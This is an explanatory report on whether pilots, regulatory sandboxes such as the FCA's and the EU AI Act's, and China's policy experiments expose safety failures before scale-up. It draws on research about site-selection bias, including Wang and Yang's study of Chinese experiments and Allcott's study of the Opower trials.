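# Do pilot programmes and regulatory sandboxes reveal AI safety problems before wider use?

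## What are pilots and sandboxes, and what counts as a safety lesson?

Governments and companies often try out a policy, service or machine on a small scale before extending it. The usual argument is that a small trial shows what can go wrong while few people can be harmed and the plans can still change. Whether trials do this in practice is an old question in public administration, and it has become pressing for AI because regulators on several continents now offer supervised trials to firms that want to bring AI products to market.

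A pilot is a policy, service or system that someone tries for a limited time or in limited places before deciding on wider use. From 2006 to 2008, for example, thirteen English local authorities gave some people who needed social care a budget to buy their own help, while a comparison group continued to receive the council's usual services. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) studied this programme and two others in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*. They point out that piloting and evaluation are separate activities, and that many pilots go ahead without formal evaluation. In 2003, the British Cabinet Office tried to reserve the word "pilot" for trials that were rigorously evaluated early, while the policy could still be adjusted, but it acknowledged in its own review that many so-called pilots did not fit this definition.

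In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms develop or test a product under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gave the example of a firm that would offer its automated investment advice platform to a limited number of customers, with a human adviser checking each recommendation before any money moved.

China's version is the experimentation point (*shidian*), a locality that tries a policy before the central government decides whether to adopt it nationally. For example, seven cities and provinces opened carbon markets in 2013 and 2014, and the national market followed in 2021.

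In a staged release, the developer widens access to a product in steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. It published only a small version in February, citing the risk of misuse, and released the full model in November.

Pilots and experimentation points are almost always live tests, with real users and real consequences. A sandbox may involve only a simulation or a review of documents, in which case it would miss problems that arise only when tired or frightened people use the system.

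### Where sandboxes came from

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, credits the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of new medicines. The Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to look into it. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* set out the plan in November 2015, and the scheme opened to applications in May 2016. Unlicensed firms could get a restricted licence covering only the test. Licensed firms could ask for guidance on how the rules applied, a waiver of particular rules, or a letter promising that the FCA would take no enforcement action over the test.

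Sandboxes are only partly like clinical trials. A drug company runs a trial because it may not sell the drug until a regulator has seen evidence that it is safe and works. The FCA hoped for four benefits from its sandbox: a quicker and perhaps cheaper route to market, easier access to finance, more products tested and possibly launched, and consumer safeguards built into new products. Allen observes in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that only the safeguards mainly address the public's needs. The other three benefit the innovating firms most directly.

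Regulatory sandboxes spread quickly. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) found 73 in 57 jurisdictions, and a companion World Bank brief (2020) reported that regulators had created more than half of the financial ones in 2018 and 2019. Other regulators set up sandboxes for self-driving vehicles and legal services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a count of 31 national AI sandboxes by 2025.

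The European Union went furthest by requiring governments to set up sandboxes, though firms can choose whether to take part. Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to push the deadline back a year to that date. At the time of the agreement, one of the 27 member states had a sandbox in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

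Ahern stresses that the EU AI Act's sandboxes differ greatly from the British model. Financial sandboxes guided firms through rules that weren't written for their products, whereas the AI Act's sandboxes operate under rules written for AI and do not suspend them. Participants that follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any damage their tests cause to others.

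Article 57 requires authorities to offer guidance and supervision with a view to identifying risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Any significant risk found must lead to adequate mitigation, and if none is possible, the authority can suspend the test. The sandboxes' five objectives, however, are legal certainty, the sharing of good practice, innovation, faster access to the market, and "evidence-based regulatory learning". Regulatory learning is what a regulator learns from a trial about its rules, its methods or the risks it oversees, so it could include safety findings but is not limited to them. When a firm leaves, the authority writes an exit report on what it and the firm did and found.

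Sandboxes are still gaining support in Europe outside AI. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed common principles for all kinds of sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. On 4 December, member states agreed on a set of such principles (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

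### What a trial is for

A trial's chance of revealing a failure depends a good deal on what its organisers want from it. They may want to find out whether something works, show that it works, help firms bring products to market, or settle a legal question. Often they want several of these at once. Ettelt and colleagues interviewed officials, evaluators and local managers from three English health and social care programmes. Every programme had more than one purpose, and in two the purpose changed partway through.

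A trial meant to find out whether something works needs ordinary sites, a comparison group and a procedure that stays the same throughout. The social care pilot had most of this at the outset. Its thirteen authorities deliberately included some with the lowest official performance rating, and it assigned budgets at random. But a fixed procedure also prevents staff from correcting problems they notice. In a randomised trial of remote health monitoring with more than 6,000 patients, local staff identified procedures that did not suit their area but could not change them because the trial protocol set them.

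When the aim is instead to show that something works, the organisers pick the most capable places, "like the expert chef doing a cooking demonstration", as Ettelt and colleagues put it. Choosing sites or participants that are better placed than average to succeed is called positive selection. It suits a demonstration but undermines a search for failures, because the pilot won't show the mistakes that an inexperienced or overstretched office would make.

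The remote monitoring programme suffered from both ambitions. Two of its three sites already had experience with the technology, and their managers had signed up to show it off. The evaluators needed patients who were new to it, so they barred the sites' existing users from the trial. The government also had a stake in the outcome, and *Policy experiments* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) recounts that Prime Minister David Cameron called the trial "a huge success" before the scientific results were out. Those results showed fewer deaths and hospital admissions among users of the monitoring equipment, but a later analysis concluded that the equipment was not cost-effective.

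Trials that help firms bring products to market also favour stronger applicants, though for better reasons. The FCA proposed to ask applicants whether they had already put resources into understanding the regulations and reducing their product's risks. This protects customers in the test, but it also makes the regulator less likely to observe careless firms, whose products might hurt people after launch. Allen also worries that a regulator working closely with firms it has chosen to help may come to see matters as they do.

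Answering a legal question may not require testing with users. The French data protection authority, CNIL, took the public employment agency France Travail into its 2024 sandbox with a generative AI tool for jobseekers. One issue was how such a tool could comply with the European rule that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. Lawyers and engineers can make progress on that question from a good description of the product. Their work would not show how often the tool gives jobseekers bad advice, and a large live test of the advice might not clarify the legal question.

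A trial can still reveal problems outside its purpose. The social care pilot was an experiment that turned into an early roll-out, yet it revealed practical problems. Officials had no established way to calculate a person's budget, and their plan to merge several streams of public money into one proved largely unworkable. Nobody could overlook these problems because they made the scheme hard to run. A failure that hurts a few people without disrupting the programme is much easier to miss, and finding it usually takes someone whose job is to look for it.

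### Four conditions for a safety lesson

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system or policy goes wrong and causes harm. The harm can be to someone's health, but also to their money or their rights. A safety lesson is knowledge of a failure mode, gained in a trial before scale-up, that could change the decision or the design. Scale-up is the extension of the trial to many more users, places or uses. Since almost any trial can claim knowledge that "could" change something, it helps to have a stricter test of whether the lesson did its work:

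1. Exposure: the trial brought the failure to light. A near miss is enough, such as a bad recommendation that the human adviser in the FCA's example stops in time. A danger that everyone knew about beforehand is not.
2. Record: someone wrote the failure down, so that people who were not there could learn of it. A firm's private log meets this condition, although it may be of little use to anyone else.
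3. Timing: both of these happened before scale-up. Where a company expands in steps, the comparison is with the next step.
4. Change: the decision or the design became different because of what the trial found.

In an invented example, a regional health service wants an automated telephone line that asks callers about their symptoms and tells them whether to see a doctor that day. It tries the line in three of its forty clinics. In the third month, a nurse reviewing recordings notices that the system treats chest pain as minor when the caller describes it as indigestion. She finds eleven such calls, and two of the callers turn out to have had heart attacks. The project board discusses her report and records it in the minutes in the fourth month, five months before the other thirty-seven clinics are due to start using the line. This meets the conditions of exposure, record and timing. But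 the health service has already signed a contract for all forty clinics and announced the opening date. The board decides that eleven calls are too few to act on, and the same software goes live everywhere on schedule, so the trial does not meet the condition of change. It would have done so if the board had told the supplier to pass every caller with chest discomfort to a nurse, even if the opening date had stayed the same.

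The English social care pilot followed much the same course, although its unwelcome finding was more about cost and practicality than harm. Less than a year into the programme, the responsible minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. The evaluators later reported that the budgets were less cost-effective and harder to introduce than officials had expected. One researcher told Ettelt and colleagues that some people at the presentation refused to believe the findings. The decision to go national had been made about two years earlier, and the findings did not affect it.

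The requirement that a trial change something is the most debatable of the four conditions. A board may examine a failure carefully, judge the risk acceptable and go ahead, and it may be right, but the case still fails the test because the trial did not alter what happened next. It is also hard to know whether a trial deserves credit for a change, since a company that fixes a fault during a trial may have learned of it from a competitor's accident. And when a trial exposes no failure, the test cannot distinguish a safe product from a dangerous one whose trial was too small or too gentle to reveal the danger.

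### Legal and commercial lessons

Many of the lessons people draw from sandboxes are legal or commercial and have little to do with failure modes. A firm or regulator learns a legal lesson when it finds out how a rule applies, such as whether an automated recommendation counts as regulated advice. A firm learns a commercial lesson when it finds out whether its product attracts customers or investors. The FCA's hypothetical test of automated advice could produce both. It could also produce a safety lesson if the advisers checking the recommendations found that the algorithm repeatedly suggested risky shares to pensioners. Success of one kind is weak evidence of success of another. Investors may back a firm whose product harms its users, and a lawful product can still fail in a way that rule-makers did not foresee.

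Most of the published evidence is about commercial outcomes. The empirical studies Allen reviews measure how much capital sandbox firms raised, how many survived and how many patents they obtained. She argues that these figures cannot show whether the products benefited anyone other than the firms.

Some lessons are hard to classify. After its work with France Travail, CNIL recommended standard prompts that direct users to enter as little personal data as possible, and filters that block terms related to sensitive matters. On the four conditions, this is a legal lesson with a useful effect on design. The measures do bear on safety, because they make a leak of private information less harmful. But the Future of Privacy Forum describes no incident in which the tool mishandled anyone's data, and the rule against collecting too much of it already applied when the work began. It would have been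 a safety lesson if jobseekers had typed their medical histories into the tool during the trial and CNIL had recommended the filters for that reason.

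## What does China's record of policy experiments show?

Since 1980, China's central government has tried out hundreds of policies in selected places, on matters from business licences to farm insurance. Economists have compared these places with those that did not host trials. Their work is some of the best evidence on how a trial is affected when the people running it stand to gain from its success.

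### From point to surface

Officials describe the method as going "from point to surface": a policy starts at a few points on the map and, if it does well, spreads across the country. The Communist Party first worked this way during the land reform of the 1940s, mainly because it could not carry out such a complicated policy everywhere at once. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made it a core principle of economic reform in the 1980s and 1990s. The economists Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe how an experiment usually proceeds:

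1. A central ministry publishes general guidelines, sometimes together with other ministries or the State Council, China's cabinet. The idea has often come from a local government that tried it first. Promising local ideas typically reach the centre within a year or two.
2. The ministry settles on the sites. Usually it picks provinces, whose governments then pick cities or counties. In about 40% of experiments, at least some localities could volunteer. In the rest, the centre assigned them.
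3. Each site publishes its own action plan, which sets out how it will put the guidelines into practice.
4. The trial expands in waves. The average experiment has had nearly three rounds and 19 sites, and has lasted a little over two years.
5. If the ministry considers the trial a success, it names some of the sites "demonstration zones" and promotes their methods to the rest of the country. A central document then turns the policy into a national one.

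The Chinese government explicitly cancels very few policy experiments. Disappointing ones stop expanding instead. For example, a trial of catastrophe insurance for farmers began in 2017 and reached 14 provinces in two waves, but no national policy followed. By contrast, a trial that separated business permits from business licences, to reduce paperwork for new firms, began in 2015, reached 24 cities in three waves and became national policy in 2018.

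These quiet endings make it hard to learn from failure. A policy may stop spreading because of harm, cost, local politics or unexpected public pressure. If no document gives the reason, officials who later consider a similar policy cannot tell why the earlier one stopped. Such a case may meet one of the four conditions for a safety lesson, a changed decision, but it lacks the record that another requires.

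### Heilmann's favourable account

In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann (2008) credits this system of experiments with transforming the economy despite a rigid bureaucracy and strong political opposition. In his account, reformers could draw on local initiative and knowledge instead of acting without knowing what would work. Heilmann calls this "experimentation under hierarchy". Local governments try things out, while the central leadership protects them from opponents, picks out the lessons that apply elsewhere and decides what becomes law. On this view, local freedom alone would not have been enough, because someone had to select among the results and spread them.

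The reform of state-owned companies is Heilmann's main example of experiments wearing down resistance. After 1978, powerful interests and ideological objections stood in the way of restructuring, but *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann, 2008) describes how a succession of experiments changed the basic rules. Such changes could take a very long time. In Heilmann's case of bankruptcy law, as recounted by the Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese think tank, officials began work on national rules in 1983, as the debts of state companies mounted, and the resulting law dates from 2007.

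Most of the benefits in this account are political, and finding out what goes wrong plays a smaller part. A trial lets reformers start before they have persuaded their opponents, and they can then cite a local success as evidence.

Heilmann also reports that experiments worked where political elites could profit from new kinds of private and foreign business, but largely failed to deliver social goods, which would have required active supervision by society and strict enforcement from the centre. *Principle-Guided Policy Experimentation in China*, an article on the abolition of the agricultural tax, summarises the argument that local officials have little reason to try social reforms because these bring neither quick economic gains nor opportunities to extract money. The article also cites a different emphasis from the scholar Wang Shaoguang, who studied the funding of rural health care and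 put more weight on the centre's capacity to start experiments.

Safety has more in common with rural health care than with foreign investment. Officials who attract a factory can show results within a year or two, but discovering that a new policy injures people leaves them with a problem to explain. Kim and O'Brien found a related difficulty with village elections and rules on open government information, both of which were meant to help monitor local officials. They trace the uneven progress of these measures partly to that purpose and to the divide between Beijing and the localities.

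### Richer places host the trials

The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates China's economic policy, has set a rule that experiment sites "should be fairly representative". Wang and Yang checked whether they were. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020, sorted them into 633 experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions, and recorded where each one took place. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in July 2025. The abstract of that version (Wang and Yang, 2025) gives the same three main findings without figures, so the numbers here come from the 2021 working paper.

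For each experiment, the researchers compared GDP per head at the trial sites with GDP per head in places that did not take part, using figures from the year before the trial. Where a province had chosen the counties, they compared those counties only with others in the same province, so that a trial in a rich province did not count as skewed merely because the province was rich.

The sites were richer than other places in 80.7% of experiments, compared with roughly half if the ministries had chosen them by lot. A statistical test at the 10% level rejected representativeness in 50.5% of experiments, compared with about 10% under random selection. The gap was often wider on measures related to the policy being tested. Farm policy experiments took place where farm output was already high, and tax policy experiments where local governments already had more revenue. The seven sites of the carbon-market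 trial were all among the most developed places in China.

The skew towards strong sites was larger for policies without a national timetable, where the government presumably had more to learn. This suggests that ministries weren't choosing strong sites just because they had already decided to adopt a policy and wanted to work out the details. The need for capable offices to run complicated policies doesn't seem to explain the skew either, since experiments run by a single ministry, which were presumably simpler, were almost as skewed as those run by several together. Wang and Yang also simulated the choices of a government that cared only about doing what it already believed to be best, and fewer than 5% of the resulting designs showed even a mild preference for richer places.

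They attribute nearly half of the skew to career incentives and political connections. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, while taking part in a failed one did not raise their chances. City leaders with a realistic prospect of promotion, meaning those far enough from retirement and with room to rise, took on more experiments than others, and such leaders are more common in richer places. When a new minister took office, the province where that minister had once worked received 28.8% more experiments from the ministry. The estimated effects of promotion prospects and connections are somewhat imprecise and, with the full set of controls, statistically significant only at the 10% level.

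Cities that had seen protests in the previous year were also less likely to become trial sites, especially when the central government chose them. Avoiding these cities is understandable, since a reform that goes badly could make unrest worse. But it makes trials less likely to include the places where people are quickest to object, and objections are one way a government learns that a policy is hurting someone.

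### Extra money during the trial

Local leaders could also influence the result once a trial had begun. To test this, Wang and Yang matched each experiment to one of six categories of county spending, such as infrastructure or farming. Counties that joined an experiment raised their spending in the matching category by about 5% per experiment, relative to changes in their other categories and in the same category elsewhere. The increase was larger where the leader had better prospects of promotion.

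When a policy went national, spending in the counties that then had to adopt it did not rise as much as it had in the pilot counties, so they applied the same rules with less extra money.

This could easily hide a failure. Suppose a city tries letting restaurants certify their own hygiene, and hires extra inspectors during the trial to avoid embarrassment. The inspectors catch the restaurants that lied. The trial goes well and the scheme spreads to cities that haven't hired extra inspectors, where the lies go unnoticed until people fall ill. Only a trial with ordinary staffing could have shown that the scheme depended on the extra inspectors.

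Wang and Yang compared the wording of action plans and found that ambitious leaders also wrote plans that differed more from those of earlier participants. They interpret this cautiously, because the differences could be useful variety or could mean that leaders passed over a method that already worked in order to have their own. Either way, a trial at one site tests partly the policy and partly the leader's version of it. Shen (2025), in *Governing policy experiments in Chinese cities*, likewise compares cities that had similar goals and starting conditions and joined the same central climate experiments, but cut carbon emissions by very different amounts.

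### Does Beijing allow for the bias?

A skewed trial need not mislead anyone who knows about the skew. China's central government could treat success in a rich, well-funded city as weaker evidence than success in an ordinary one. To test whether it does, Wang and Yang looked for lucky events that would improve a trial's results without improving the policy. If the government corrected for such luck, the luck would not affect which policies it adopted nationally.

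County governments earn large sums by converting farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on luck. A county with flat land earns more when national interest rates move in developers' favour, whatever policy it is testing. Wang and Yang used terrain and interest rates to isolate the part of a county's land revenue that had nothing to do with the experiment. They estimate that when such a windfall doubled a site's land revenue, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

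The other kind came from changes of leadership. Sometimes a new party secretary arrived in a city after an experiment had begun there, and had more to gain from a promotion than the predecessor. The policy stayed the same, but the new secretary had a stronger motive to make it look good. A one-standard-deviation increase in the leader's career incentive raised the policy's chance of national adoption by 7.1 percentage points. Changes of leadership before the experiment had no such effect, which makes it less likely that some general feature of high-turnover cities explains the result.

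These effects are real but modest, given that about half of completed experiments led to national policies anyway. The evidence is consistent with a government that corrects for some, but not all, of the bias. The land test also assumes that a windfall mattered only through its effect on the trial's results, which outsiders cannot fully check. If counties with money to spare also lobbied harder for the policy, part of the effect would reflect their influence rather than a mistake by the central government.

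Wang and Yang found that policies that went national had a 74% smaller effect on economic growth in the places that adopted them later than at the trial sites. A policy that added one percentage point to growth at the trial sites would, on average, have added about a quarter of a point elsewhere. The gap has several causes, including richer trial sites, keener officials there and differences in how places carried out the policy, and the researchers found no clean way to separate them.

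Places that resembled the trial sites did better than the rest. Wang and Yang combined income per head, local revenue and local spending into a single measure of how much a county differed from the sites. A county one standard deviation further away grew by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points less per year after the policy arrived, when average growth was about 8%. This result holds when the comparison allows for differences between policies, but a similar pattern for the career incentives of local leaders disappears. Since the sites were mostly rich, the result for economic conditions implies that the experiments produced policies that suited rich places.

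### A reform that helped rich counties and hurt poor ones

One experiment ran long enough, and in enough different places, to show how the choice of sites can affect whether a policy is judged a success. A Chinese county normally answers to a city-level government, called a prefecture, which answers to the province. In the early 2000s, the central government began to let provinces bypass the prefectures and deal with counties directly, which gave counties more control over their finances and was meant to speed up growth. The experiment ended in 2015, after 1,246 counties had joined in more than ten waves.

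The first counties chosen were much richer than the others. In the first two years, the t-statistic for the difference in income, which compares the size of a gap with what chance would tend to produce, was as high as 9.1. A value above about 2 is usually taken as a sign of a real difference. The provinces then turned to poorer counties, and by 2007 the t-statistic had fallen to minus 6.2. Towards the end, the chosen counties were closer to representative.

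Wang and Yang estimated that richer counties grew faster after joining the reform, while poorer ones did worse than they would have otherwise. The timing of joining does not explain the difference, even if early counties could perhaps draw business away from their neighbours, because the few poor counties that joined in the early waves lost about as much as those that joined later. If the reform had been applied to the whole country, its average effect would have been about zero.

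The reform looked like a success in its first two years. The damage became apparent because the trial continued and moved to places that were less likely to do well. The government never adopted the reform nationally, so at first sight the system worked.

The case is less clear when measured against the four conditions. The trial did expose a failure mode, though the harm was slower growth rather than injury. Wang and Yang documented it only years afterwards, from economic statistics, and their account does not establish whether officials had noticed the losses at the time. A trial in 1,246 counties is already a very large programme, and many poor counties had lost growth before anyone decided against expanding it further. That decision was right on this evidence, but it is unknown whether the losses in poor counties were the reason for it, and an experiment that simply stops expanding leaves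 little evidence of why it stopped.

### Did the trials filter out bad policies?

About 46% of completed experiments never became national policy, which is the strongest evidence that Chinese trials are not just for show. The real rate of rejection is probably higher, because Wang and Yang could only count experiments that the central government had formally endorsed. Their data therefore leave out local ideas that failed before reaching a ministry.

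Some experiments left little to decide, however, because the government had already planned national adoption. In about 31% of cases, it had published a timetable before the trial began, much as the British minister announced national social care budgets before the evaluators had finished. By the end of the data, about 62% of the policies with a timetable had gone national, compared with 36% of those without one. Some of the others with a timetable were still in trials.

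The government rejected many policies, but not necessarily the right ones, because luck in the land market and the ambition of a new party secretary both affected the outcome. Wang and Yang also found that policies tested at more representative sites were less likely to be adopted nationally, especially where the government had been unsure of the policy at the start. One explanation is that some weaknesses are easier to see in ordinary places than in rich ones. Another is that ministries give the best sites to the policies they already favour. Wang and Yang lean towards the first explanation but call the evidence only suggestive.

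Governments can also improve how they choose sites. The preference for richer places declined modestly over the four decades, which may mean that the central government learned from experience. When the central government assigned the sites, they passed the test of representativeness in 61% of experiments, compared with 36% when localities could volunteer. Assigning sites therefore partly addresses the problem that the keenest places come forward first, but central officials had biases of their own. Almost all of the favouring of ministers' former provinces occurred in assigned experiments, as did most of the avoidance of places with protests.

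Wang and Yang acknowledge that they did not assess whether China would have been better off without experiments. Without trials, the government might have introduced all 633 policies everywhere at once, including the 46% that it later dropped. A trial that exaggerates a policy's benefits can still prevent a disaster if the harm is large enough to be noticed despite the exaggeration.

### Trials as persuasion

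All this assumes that the central government runs experiments to learn. In the model in *Political Stake and Policy Experimentation* (Chen, Luo and Xi, 2024), a reforming faction instead uses a trial to win the consent of a conservative faction. The reformers design the trial, and the conservatives can veto the policy after seeing the result. Both factions care about the economy, but adopting the reform also shifts some power from the conservatives to the reformers.

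In the model, the current policy is worth *q* to the economy and the reform is worth an unknown amount *θ*. The reform would also shift political power worth *b* from the conservatives to the reformers. The conservatives agree only if they expect *θ* − *b* to be at least *q*. The reformers want the reform whenever *θ* + *b* exceeds *q*, so they would accept a reform that does some economic damage.

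In an invented example, the reform is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and the current policy is worth 5.

- If *b* is 1, the conservatives need to expect a value of at least 6, while the reformers want anything above 4. The reformers design a trial that succeeds whenever the reform is worth more than 4. Reforms above 4 are worth 7 on average, so a success is enough to convince the conservatives. Reforms worth between 4 and 5 then go ahead even though they leave the economy worse off.
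- If *b* is 3, the conservatives hold out for an expected value of 8. A success can convince them only if the trial fails every reform worth less than 6, since reforms above 6 are worth 8 on average. Reforms worth between 5 and 6 now fail, even though they would have helped.

A trial that revealed the reform's exact value would not suit the reformers in either case. If *b* is 1, for instance, the conservatives would veto any reform they knew to be worth between 5 and 6. Chen and colleagues conclude that perfectly accurate experiments are almost never in a reformer's interest when power is at stake.

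Chen and colleagues draw their Chinese evidence from the household responsibility system, which gave peasant families the right to manage their own farming from the late 1970s. The party was sharply divided over the system because it seemed to threaten state ownership of land, and the leadership settled the dispute through small-scale experiments. The researchers measured the political stakes by the relative size of the factions in power. As their model predicts, counties with moderate stakes were more likely to experiment than those with very low or very high stakes.

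Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public*, argue that Chinese decision-makers also use pilots to build agreement among ordinary citizens on controversial social policies.

Wang and Yang considered persuasion as a motive, but their simulations could not reproduce the skew they observed. However, they modelled an audience that disagrees about whether the policy will work. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the two sides share the same expectations and disagree because one of them will lose power. The land windfalls do not show whether the government wanted to persuade or to learn, since a lucky result would help to persuade opponents just as it would help to mislead a government that wanted to learn.

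The disagreement affects how one would fix the system. If Beijing misreads its trials, better statistics would help. If reformers arrange favourable trials on purpose, they already know about the bias, so someone outside their control would have to choose the sites and report the results. The difference matters little to people whom the policy might harm, because in both cases the trials take place where the harm is less likely to appear.

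### Experimentation under Xi Jinping

The number of new experiments rose from fewer than ten a year in the 1980s and 1990s to a peak of 76 in 2013, the year Xi Jinping became president. By 2020 the number had nearly halved. Wang and Yang attribute part of the fall to many ministries taking direct control of their local branches, which left local governments less room to experiment.

Chinese policymaking as a whole seems to have become more centralised after 2013. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced more than 115,000 policy keywords through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. Over the whole period, about 80% of new policy ideas first appeared at the local level, and the central government later adopted nearly a quarter of those. After 2013, however, the share of policies that came from the top rose by about 30%, and local governments became twice as likely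 to copy central directives word for word.

Promotion patterns changed in the same direction. Before 2013, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative than average had about 8% better prospects of promotion. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials gained a similar one from carrying out central orders quickly and thoroughly. Leaders who once had a reason to volunteer for trials and make them look successful now have little reason to volunteer, or to report that an order from Beijing does not work in their area.

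Luo and colleagues found that industrial policies from the central government were 18% to 22% less well matched to local industry and private investment than policies that began locally. Central targets led some provinces with little wind to build wind farms that could not cover their costs. The researchers estimate that such mismatches cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output a year, and judge that the costs of centralisation are more than four times its benefits. These estimates cover only industrial policy, and central control may serve other purposes better. One of its benefits is that rivalry between officials no longer stops good ideas from spreading. Under the older system, cities were less likely to copy each other if their leaders were competing for the same promotions.

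Together, the two studies suggest that a biased trial can be better than no trial. The low-wind provinces with idle wind farms would have benefited from a local trial, even one run by an official hoping for promotion.

Scholars disagree on how far experimentation has declined. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023) describes a dispute between those who stress the political risks of experimentation and those who think the regime needs local experiments to survive. In *Institutionalized trial and error* (2025), Liu and Huang studied special zones for rural reform and see a turn towards experiments that follow formal rules.

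### Harms other than slower growth

Wang and Yang measured economic growth and national adoption. They did not count injuries, deaths or violations of rights, so we cannot tell from their figures how many dangerous policies the trials caught or missed. The 74% figure does not measure the share of harms that trials overlook. Their findings about sites and spending also apply to safety, but how much they matter there is a guess.

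Social credit, the Chinese effort to record and reward trustworthy behaviour, is a more relevant example. In 2010 Suining county in Jiangsu province began scoring its residents and grading them from A to D. They could lose points for drunk driving, but also for petitioning the authorities in ways that officials disliked, and a low grade could count against them in dealings with the government. Chinese newspapers attacked the scheme. The central government later named model cities for social credit, some of which ran their own points schemes. In December 2020 the State Council's general office ordered local governments to record and punish untrustworthy conduct only where laws or national rules allowed it. China has never introduced a single national score for its citizens.

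The Suining trial exposed a harm early, the press reported it, and national rules eventually became stricter. It is much less certain that the trial caused this change, because ten years passed in between and other cities' schemes also drew criticism during that time. Journalists drew attention to the harm in Suining, rather than the county government, which had designed the penalties and ran the trial. This fits Heilmann's view that experiments with social goods need active supervision by society.

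## Why do trial results weaken when a programme grows?

Wang and Yang found that the effect of Chinese policies fell by 74% when the policies spread beyond their trial sites. Several causes could explain the drop. A trial can take place where the programme works best, and staff may try harder during the trial. A different organisation may run the expansion, and the programme may work differently once everyone takes part. Researchers elsewhere have isolated some of these causes by studying a programme that ran in nearly the same form at many sites, or by randomly assigning the organisation in charge.

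### The selection formula

Suppose a policy has its own effect in each county, *τ*. Let *S* be 1 for a county that hosts the trial and 0 for one that does not, and let *p* be the share of counties that host it. Then:

average effect in the chosen counties − average effect in all counties = Cov(*S*, *τ*) / *p*

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive here if counties with larger effects are more likely to host the trial. The average effect in the chosen counties is the average of *S* × *τ* over all counties, divided by *p*. The covariance is that same average of *S* × *τ* minus *p* times the average effect in all counties. Dividing the covariance by *p* therefore gives the average effect in the chosen counties minus the average effect in all counties, as the formula states.

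If a policy yields +5 in 20 of 100 counties and −1 in the other 80, its true average effect is 0.2. The government runs a trial in ten of these counties, eight that gain and two that lose, and measures an average effect of (8 × 5 − 2 × 1) / 10, or 3.8. The trial therefore overstates the true average by 3.6. This gap equals the covariance between a county's inclusion in the trial and the policy's effect there (0.38 − 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.36), divided by the share of counties in the trial (0.10).

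Adding sites doesn't help if the organisers keep choosing them in the same way. Doubling the trial to 16 counties that gain and four that lose would give the same result, 3.8.

An average can also hide harm. Two of the ten trial counties got worse, but a report that gave only the average of 3.8 would not show this. If the organisers published all ten results, readers could investigate what those two counties had in common and how many other counties were like them.

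If the organisers know which trait separates the two groups, they can correct the result by giving the two losing counties 80% of the weight, since counties of that kind make up 80% of the country. That brings the estimate back to 0.2. The correction fails when nobody has recorded the trait.

*A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) discusses a Chinese firm that tested working from home on volunteers and found large gains in productivity. The firm could compare the volunteers' commuting times with everyone else's, but not their ability to motivate themselves. Andrews and Oster show that the bias in applying a trial's result to a wider group depends on how much people privately know about their own prospects. If people join a trial because of the benefit they expect, the true bias is a multiple of the bias estimated from recorded traits. Halving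 the share of the variation in effects that those traits explain doubles that multiple.

Private knowledge matters even more when a trial might hurt someone. *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings* (Ahlin, 2023) models an experimenter who must find a site willing to test a risky treatment. Sites decide whether to take part based on their own forecasts of the treatment's effects. A hospital manager who suspects that the night shift couldn't cope with a new system has a good reason to decline, and the trial then loses the site where the system was most likely to fail.

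### The same letter at 111 sites

The best measurement of site selection comes from a programme to save electricity. The American company Opower mails households a two-page report that compares their energy use with that of their 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized houses and suggests ways to use less. Nearly all the electricity companies that buy the service withhold the reports from a randomly chosen control group. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) combined 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 companies. The reports were much the same everywhere, so differences in how companies ran the programme are unlikely to explain much of the variation in results.

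The first ten sites included 508,000 households and cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used data from these sites to forecast savings at the next 101, adjusting for features such as house size and heating. The later sites saved 1.26% on average. The forecasts were too high by 0.41 or 0.66 percentage points, depending on the method. In the first year of a national programme, that error would amount to $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

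The worse of the two forecasts was wrong because it adjusted for electric heating. The adjustment was sensible, since homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials. The later sites had more of these homes, so the adjustment raised the forecast, but savings fell.

Part of the decline happened within companies, which often sent the letters first to their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Results also fell from earlier companies to later ones. Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up earlier, and their customers responded more. Investor-owned companies, whose customers responded less, mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked or until states tightened their conservation rules. Together, the recorded differences between companies explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites.

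The bias between companies seems to have been largely unplanned. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 companies to get their first ten and took those that agreed. Neither side knew then whether the letters would work on a large scale. Trial organisers can therefore end up with sites that make a programme look better than it would elsewhere, without meaning to deceive anyone.

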